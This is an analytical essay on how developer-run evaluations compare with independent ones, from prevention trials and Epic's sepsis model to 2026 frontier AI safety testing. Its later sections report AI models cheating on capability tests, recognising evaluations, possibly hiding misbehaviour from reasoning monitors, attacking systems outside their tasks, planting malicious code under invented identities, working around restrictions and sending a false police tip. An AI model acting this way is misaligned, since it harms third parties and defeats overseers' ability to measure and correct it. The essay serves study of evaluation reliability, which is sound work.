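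Control over the whole project may matter more than who analyses the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looks at 409 trials with at least some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials analysed only by company staff and in 87% of the rest, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

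Developers don't always report larger effects than outsiders do. Across 42 evaluations of police strategies such as hot spot patrols and crackdowns on drug markets, effects were no larger when the evaluator had been closely involved in planning or running the strategy. But an academic who helps a police department plan patrols has less at stake than someone with a product to sell, like PredPol's co-founders.

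Animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, are another exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller benefits in the industry-sponsored studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. The sponsors' interests seem to have affected the write-up more than the measurements.

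### Bias or better delivery

Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, discusses two explanations for the gap. On the cynical view, developers have money, reputation or beliefs at stake, and this biases their choices about design, analysis and reporting, even without fraud. A researcher who measures ten outcomes and sincerely believes in the programme can easily find reasons to emphasise the two that improved. On the high-fidelity view, the developer's results are better because the programme worked better in the developer's trial. The developer trains the staff and notices and corrects skipped sessions, while an outsider may be testing a version delivered with less care.

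Eisner argues that the evidence can't rule out a substantial bias. He cites four programmes, including an anti-bullying programme and a parenting course, that showed benefits in developers' trials but not in independent ones.

The high-fidelity view, that developers get larger effects because they deliver programmes better, is also plausible. Reviews covering more than 500 studies of prevention programmes suggest that good delivery makes effects two to three times as large, which would be enough to produce the gap Wolf and colleagues found. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a meta-analysis, also reports larger effects when the developer was involved, and the reviewers accept that either explanation could be right.

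Some observations would help to tell the two views apart:

| Observation | Cynical view predicts | High-fidelity view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reanalyses the developer's own data | The effect shrinks | The effect stays the same |
| The developer runs the programme and an outsider evaluates it | The effect is small | The effect is large |
| Delivery varies within an independent trial | It makes little difference | Better delivery gives larger effects |
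| Developers register their analysis in advance | Their effects shrink | Their effects stay the same |

Reanalysis is the cleanest of these tests because the programme, staff and participants stay the same. In *What Evidence for Prevention?*, Eisner (2007) reanalysed a Swiss trial of 1,423 children in 84 school classes. The trial's researchers had randomly assigned the classes to a parenting course, a life-skills course, both or neither. Their press release announced that participating children were less aggressive, felt healthier and smoked less.

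Eisner used the team's published averages to calculate how much each group had changed by five months after the courses, compared with the control group. The mean of 27 such comparisons was −0.04 standard deviations, so the children in the courses did very slightly worse. Fifteen comparisons favoured the control group and ten favoured the courses. Only one in each direction was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. He left out smoking because the reports contained no smoking figures from before the courses.

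The original team had apparently misread its own statistics. Its model tested whether the groups differed, whether children changed over time, and whether some groups changed more than others. Only the third test shows whether the courses worked, because children in the control group also change as they get older. The team reported that all results were significant without making clear which test it meant. This is strong evidence that analysis and reporting can produce an apparent success where there was none, but it is only one trial, and Eisner picked it because its results looked too good.

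The evidence is mixed on whether better delivery improves results. In an independent trial of Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at risk of drug use, harmful behaviour increased, and it increased more where staff followed the programme more closely. An independent trial of Project ALERT, a school drug-prevention programme, found no effect overall, but a later analysis found less smoking and cannabis use among pupils whose group leaders were more conscientious and sociable. That supports the high-fidelity view, although researchers who look for a subgroup with good results can often find one by chance.

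Which of the two explanations is right matters less to a buyer than to science. If a programme works only when its inventor supervises it, the inventor's result is real, but a city that buys the programme without the inventor won't get the same result.

### The replies to Eisner

Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that Eisner looks for bias in only one direction. Independent evaluators may want to "get a scalp", or may expect a negative finding to attract more attention. Their example is a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, whose independent evaluators concluded that police patrols didn't affect crime. It covered only 15 patrol beats, too few for even the substantial differences in robbery it recorded to be statistically significant. A later trial with 110 hot spots found that patrols did affect crime.

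They also offer a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. In four Canberra trials that they had helped to develop and analysed themselves, the average effect on reconvictions was zero. In eight trials with independent evaluators, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, it was −0.19 standard deviations, meaning fewer reconvictions. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is only just statistically significant.

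The British trials also fit the second row of the table, because Sherman and Strang ran the programme and a team led by Joanna Shapland evaluated it. The evaluation found 27% fewer reconvictions, as the high-fidelity view would predict. But it wasn't fully independent, because Sherman read a draft and suggested counting how often people were reconvicted, instead of only whether they were, and combining all seven trials. The statistically significant result came from the analysis that Shapland's team added in response. The suggestion was reasonable, and evaluators normally let developers comment on drafts, but this is the sort of influence that Eisner worries about. The Indianapolis trial, which Sherman had nothing to do with after writing the grant proposal, had a similar effect (−0.20) and carries about half the weight in the average.

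Sherman and Strang add, probably rightly, that published reports seldom reveal such details, so reviewers can't reliably sort evaluators into developers and outsiders. In *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests* (2015), Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues checked 134 articles co-written by developers of four psychological and social programmes. The conflict-of-interest statement was missing or inadequate in 92 of them. If reviewers count some of these studies as independent, they will underestimate the gap between developers' and outsiders' results.

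Sometimes there are too few independent evaluations to compare with the developer's own. *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?* reviewed research on Triple P, the parenting course used in the Swiss trial. People affiliated with the programme had written or influenced every paper but one, and only one paper declared a conflict of interest. The programme's defenders replied that one of the reviewers had co-written another parenting programme.

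Another reply came from a developer of a home-visiting programme for young mothers, who accepts that self-interest affects research but thinks outside evaluation can come too early. A complicated programme may need years of adjustment, and an early negative result could end one that would eventually have worked. This is a good argument against judging prototypes, but it doesn't help a vendor that is already selling the finished product.

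### Outsiders test later and on a larger scale

A gap can also appear when everybody is unbiased and delivery is equally good. Suppose that many developers each test a programme with 90 children in the treatment group and 90 in the control group, and that every programme has a true effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.15, so a result must reach about 0.29 to be significant. About 6% of the trials will reach that by chance, with an average result of 0.36. If only the programmes with significant results go on sale, large independent trials will later find an average effect of 0.06, one sixth of what the developers reported.

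An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is realistic for a large education trial. It was the mean across the 141 trials that Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019). Two funders, in Britain and the United States, had commissioned the trials from independent evaluators. The trials were often too small to detect effects of that size reliably. Their 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average, so a trial with a typical result couldn't distinguish a useful programme from a slightly harmful one.

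Research in other fields also suggests that early results from small trials tend to be too good. Petrosino (1997), in *'What Works?' Revisited Again*, found much larger effects in small trials of rehabilitation programmes than in those with 300 or more people. Ioannidis (2005) followed up 45 famous medical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research of similar or better quality contradicted seven and found weaker effects for another seven. Among the randomised trials, those with contradicted or weakened results had been smaller than the rest.

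Axford, Berry and colleagues, in *Promoting learning from null or negative results in prevention science trials* (2020), suggest several reasons why recent trials so often find no effect. Besides the developer's absence, these include stricter reporting rules, moves to new countries or settings that the programme wasn't designed for, and better ordinary services. If schools already teach part of what a programme contains, the control group improves too and the measured benefit shrinks.

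Reviews of programmes to prevent school suspensions and expulsions show how hard it is to separate the effect of who evaluates a programme from the effect of the conditions it is tested under. The 2018 review, *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, found an average effect of 0.43 in studies that tested a programme under ideal conditions and 0.13 in routine evaluations. The 2025 update by Valdebenito, Gaffney and colleagues, published under the same title, found an overall effect of 0.104, and only 0.055 in independent evaluations. Developers probably work under ideal conditions more often than outsiders do, so the two comparisons may reflect the same underlying difference.

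### Epic's sepsis alert

With AI software, the developer and an outsider can sometimes evaluate the same model, which removes most of the uncertainty about delivery. Epic, an American electronic medical records company, also supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

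Epic told its customers that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

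In 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%, the patient developed sepsis. With a threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Stays |
|---|---|
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| With an alert and sepsis, where doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time | 183 |

The detection rate was 33% and the precision was 12%. The last row matters most to a hospital, because an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating adds little. About 38 patients had alerts for each patient counted in that row.

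Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. According to the team, Epic's definition relied on billing records and on when doctors began treatment. The team instead used clinical criteria, such as signs of organ failure, to work out when the illness began. Epic's model also counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A model that learns from doctors' decisions can score well by predicting what doctors have already noticed, but such predictions are not very useful.

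The gap between 0.63 and 0.76 is also partly due to how Wong and colleagues calculated their main figure. They took each patient's highest score during the stay, but stopped counting when sepsis began. Patients without sepsis therefore had more time to reach a high score by chance, which lowers the AUC. When they checked whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, much closer to Epic's range but still no higher than the bottom of it.

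Epic replied that the study was hypothetical because the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Choosing a different threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Retraining the model on local data could change the AUC.

Other outsiders have confirmed Epic's figure. John Cull and colleagues (2023) found an AUC of 0.83 and a precision of 34% at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina. Deaths among sepsis patients fell after the hospitals introduced the alerts, though this was a before-and-after comparison. Even a mediocre predictor can be useful if it prompts someone to check the patient. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists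 saw the alerts.

Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, showed that the model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when the scores being counted were produced. When they counted scores from the entire hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic had claimed. It dropped to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected, the model did about as well as guessing.

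Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, it adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. But because hospitals may now run differently trained models, an accuracy figure from one is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

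### What the pattern says about a single vendor

The ratio of 1.7 is an average for education programmes, and individual claims vary widely around it, so dividing a vendor's figure by 1.7 does not reliably give the true value. Epic's reported AUC, for example, was too high for Michigan but about right for South Carolina.

The average does justify giving less weight to a favourable result from the seller. In an invented example, half of all products work. Independent evaluators report success for 80% of the products that work and 20% of those that don't, so a product they report as successful has an 80% chance of working. Vendors report success for 90% of the products that work and 50% of those that don't, so a product with a favourable vendor report has a 64% chance of working. The vendor's report is still evidence, but it raises a buyer's estimate by only 14 percentage points, compared with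 30 for the independent report.

A buyer can usually learn more from the details of a claim than from who made it. Before switching on the sepsis model's alerts, for example, a hospital could have asked how Epic had defined sepsis and whether the scores came before or after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

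## Safety evaluations that frontier AI developers report on their own models

The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because its own hospital already used it. Outsiders usually need a frontier AI developer's help to check its safety claims, because the most informative tests involve unreleased models, versions without safeguards, or internal records. Most published evidence on the safety of frontier models therefore comes from the companies that build them. Outside tests in 2026 confirmed some of the companies' most important conclusions but also found misbehaviour that a company's own tests had missed.

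### What a system card contains

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, covers unsafe answers, resistance to manipulation, and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer and users want). It also covers dangerous abilities, which OpenAI rates under its own Preparedness Framework. A rating of "High" or "Critical" requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity (a first for its models), High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to improve AI.

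Many of the results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Share of trials in which the model... | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
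| caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed and ran these tests, often used its other models as graders, and wrote the card. An internal advisory group advised that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch, and the company's leaders made the decision. Several outside groups also tested Astra, and the card summarises their results.

OpenAI also sets the thresholds its models are tested against. Four tests check whether a model could help an expert create a new biological threat. Astra came closest to the threshold on the test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Both models would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. For three of them, it says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it drew on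 internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Developers also change their tests. OpenAI retired several because recent models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. This is sensible, but it makes new models harder to compare with older ones. Anthropic has revised its pass marks too, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

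Readers also need to know which version of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test of one form may be weak evidence about the other.

Both companies publish their corrections. Two days after publication, Anthropic fixed several figures that were labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up incorrectly. Six days after release, it also expanded the alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. SoundThinking's 97% accuracy figure has never had a comparable public record of changes.

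### Claims that succeed by finding nothing

A company that sells gunshot detectors or crime predictions has to find an effect before it can claim success, but an AI developer can make many safety claims if its tests don't find a dangerous ability or bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

Low statistical power made it hard to show in the Shreveport and Philadelphia trials that predictive policing worked, but in a safety evaluation it makes it easier to report that nothing is wrong. A team with two weeks before a launch may run fewer trials, try fewer ways of drawing out an ability, and honestly report that it found nothing.

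A developer can avoid the problem by treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. A weak test then doesn't help the developer, because it can't rule anything out. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Four weeks later, it concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. This conclusion went partly against its own interest because the rating required expensive safeguards, but it also signaled to customers that the model was extremely capable.

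### Zero failures in 300 trials

If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small *n*, that is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time.

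| Clean trials | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 220,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |

Astra's 0% rate for getting round the automatic reviewer probably belongs near the second row. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of cases, which implies at least 286 trials. If Astra had about as many, its true rate could be as high as 1%, but Sol's 5% is still clearly worse.

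The last row comes from a much larger test. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each continue 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, starting from the same point and using simulated tools. A monitoring system then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Neither model received a 4, the rating for misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, for actions such as finding a password and using it without permission, and Sol received 73. Astra's count is 53% lower, with a 95% range of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

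These calculations assume that the evaluators notice every failure. If a monitor catches only a share *s* of failures, the limit for a clean record rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

The monitor in this test relied heavily on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect rather than less frequent. ShotSpotter's errors present the same difficulty, because they are counted only when somebody reports them.

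### One attempt or a hundred

A low failure rate per attempt can also give false comfort when somebody can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At 1% per attempt, this reaches 63% after 100 attempts.

Prompt injection is one such attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and hopes that an AI agent will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted these attacks on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for the previous model. If every query carried the same risk, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries.

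Gray Swan, an outside company, tested the same weakness with 1,810 attacks and reported the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This measure is more useful because it better reflects what a determined attacker would do, but it doesn't directly show the chance of success over 100 attempts. For Astra, that chance would be about 45% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, but it would stay close to 8.5% if a few scenarios were very weak and the rest very strong.

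Readers also need to know the denominator of a reported rate. Digital Applied quotes a 0.41% success rate for prompt injection in coding tasks from Anthropic's June card, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the defence is excellent.

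### Failing to draw out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators give the model good instructions, suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and remove its tendency to refuse. When elicitation is poor, a capable model looks harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on what its models can do, since more training or better tools could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

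The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's conclusion. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

Refusals can hide an ability too. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra's scores imply that it answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong and refused the other 16. Depending on what happens to the refusals, it scored:

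| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% |
| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count them as correct | 90% |

OpenAI used the last figure, the most cautious, and treated Astra as above the threshold. An outside result suggests that its biology scores are otherwise reliable. SecureBio, a non-profit, reported 57.8% on a virology test, excluding refusals. On what appears to be the same test, OpenAI got 55.8% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.1% when it counted them as correct.

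Another biology test was much less informative. It gave the model five candidate proteins without saying that exactly one would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. Both were well below the 30% threshold, so Astra's zero looked reassuring. But a model that picked one protein at random would presumably be right 20% of the time. Scores so far below that suggest that the models were choosing several proteins or none, in which case the scores are poor evidence of how much biology they know. OpenAI also noticed that some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many proteins would bind from a setting whose name contained "single_true". It has now retired the test.

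Cheating can leave even a careful evaluator without a usable number. METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or broke its rules, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) got these results:

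| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still agreed with OpenAI that Sol was below the Critical level for self-improvement, based on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if METR had relied on its own measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

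Developers sometimes find more than outsiders do because they are better at eliciting a model's capabilities. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

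OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a widely used browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found less danger. It tested different targets, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the extra time and helpers in OpenAI's test may well explain part of the gap. When an outside evaluator finds less danger than the developer did, the developer has not necessarily exaggerated.

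### Models that recognise tests

A model may also get a clean result because it detected that it was being tested. Evaluators usually check the model's written reasoning for signs of this. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test Astra, with access to its reasoning for two of them. The share of samples in which Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

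In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

How much difference could recognition make? Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests, chosen at random, and always behaves well in them. If its measured failure rate is *m*, its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is

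$$\frac{m}{1-r}$$

If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.17% implies a true rate of 0.34%, which is still low. But this assumes that recognition is random, which is unlikely. The situations most likely to make a model misbehave may also look most like tests, and the true rate could then be many times higher. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's August risk report lists this among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

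OpenAI checked for test awareness in its simulation of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness was not the only reason Astra did better, although the check could not exclude awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning.

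GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about several incidents. In June, METR wrote that it found these disclosures somewhat reassuring because they showed that OpenAI had been able to catch such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR added that it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

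Astra, released less than three months later, shows far fewer problems. Either better training or better concealment could explain this. OpenAI gives some evidence for better training. It built two of its tests, including the one with the automatic reviewer, after training had finished, so the model can't have learned to pass those tests specifically. But a model that has learned to behave well when observed would pass new tests too.

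Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes risks only when it believes that nothing is real.

### The British tests of the Astra models

The clearest case of an outsider confirming a developer's claim concerns hacking. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the institute designed the network to be secure and planted no way in. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs and that a technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

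A model can qualify as Critical under OpenAI's framework by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. AISI's test comes close to this description, and the institute says the results support the rating for both models. However, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

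Twelve runs are enough here because AISI was looking for an ability and found it, and showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. By the same reasoning as for zero failures, 12 successes out of 12 mean that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time. In a safety test, 12 runs without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 22%.

OpenAI and AISI got different results when they tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. OpenAI ran its test after an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and Astra never attacked the planted targets. In its alignment tests, AISI gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked systems on the simulated internet that were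 not part of the challenge. In some cases it invented identities and offered helpful contributions to a software project so that its developers would trust it and accept malicious code.

When AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. That suggests explicit prohibitions help, but users can't be relied on to list everything an agent mustn't do. Astra often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 12% figure overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

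Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test involved two planted targets in one kind of challenge, and OpenAI warns in its card that a rate of zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI tested a different temptation and found a problem. In another set of tests, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. OpenAI included AISI's findings in the card's alignment section, whereas most police technology vendors don't publish unwelcome results so openly. But the seven points at the start of the card leave out AISI's findings and include the claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

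### What METR could see and publish

METR reviewed several models and reports in 2026, on very different terms:

| Subject | Month | What METR had to work with | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | The model, a version without refusals, its reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 212 test scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 working days with the model | Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version |
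| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Evidence including five tasks run over 10 working days | Same as for Mythos 5.1 |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | October | Only the risk report itself | Anthropic could redact or veto it |
| AI research at Anthropic | November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

None of these reviews meets all four conditions for an independent evaluation: outside control of the question, data, method and publication. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment. Readers who see only that an outside group tested the model before release could easily assume it did both.

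Developers don't seem to have used these powers to change METR's conclusions. METR says that OpenAI's review of the Sol evaluation was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions were altered during Anthropic's review. But METR warns that the public shouldn't treat its work on Sol as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

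The November review shows what a public safety report can leave out. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though exceeding 2 also seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have given readers a better idea of it.

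METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR disagrees about how close the models were to being dangerous, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is narrower than those over ShotSpotter, since both sides had seen the same internal data and reached the same overall conclusion about risk. It still matters, because an early warning threshold is of little use if a company realises only later that its models have crossed it.

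Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, especially if faster progress is a danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR could at least say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

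### Incidents discovered afterwards

A developer's safety record is incomplete if the developer hasn't searched thoroughly for failures. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

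Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the false tip was marked as spam. But the company took about two months to detect and report it, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". Anyone who read Anthropic's safety reports in August could not have known about the tip. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the incidents and suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its disclosure also shows that a developer may report "no known incidents" because nobody has looked for them yet.

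Anthropic also disclosed that four models had reached the open internet during security tests. It found them by searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given the models access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

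These cases make it harder to dismiss AISI's result for Astra on the grounds that the model suspected a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can still do damage if that belief is wrong. The cases also show that outside involvement doesn't guarantee a good test, because the same outside partner built all four evaluations. In tests that ran inside its own protective software, Anthropic found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden external systems, though it did find setup errors that models had used (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The finding of no breakouts, like other findings of zero, depends on how well the automated search works.

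### Claims about faster work

Developers also publish figures on how much their models help people work. These resemble police technology claims more closely, because the company has to find an effect and people's impressions of it can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

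That result no longer describes current tools. In METR's 2026 follow-up, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither difference was statistically significant. Many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. The finding that people misjudge their own speed is likely to remain true for longer than either estimate.

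Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may be biased in favour of work by a similar model. A consistent bias would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

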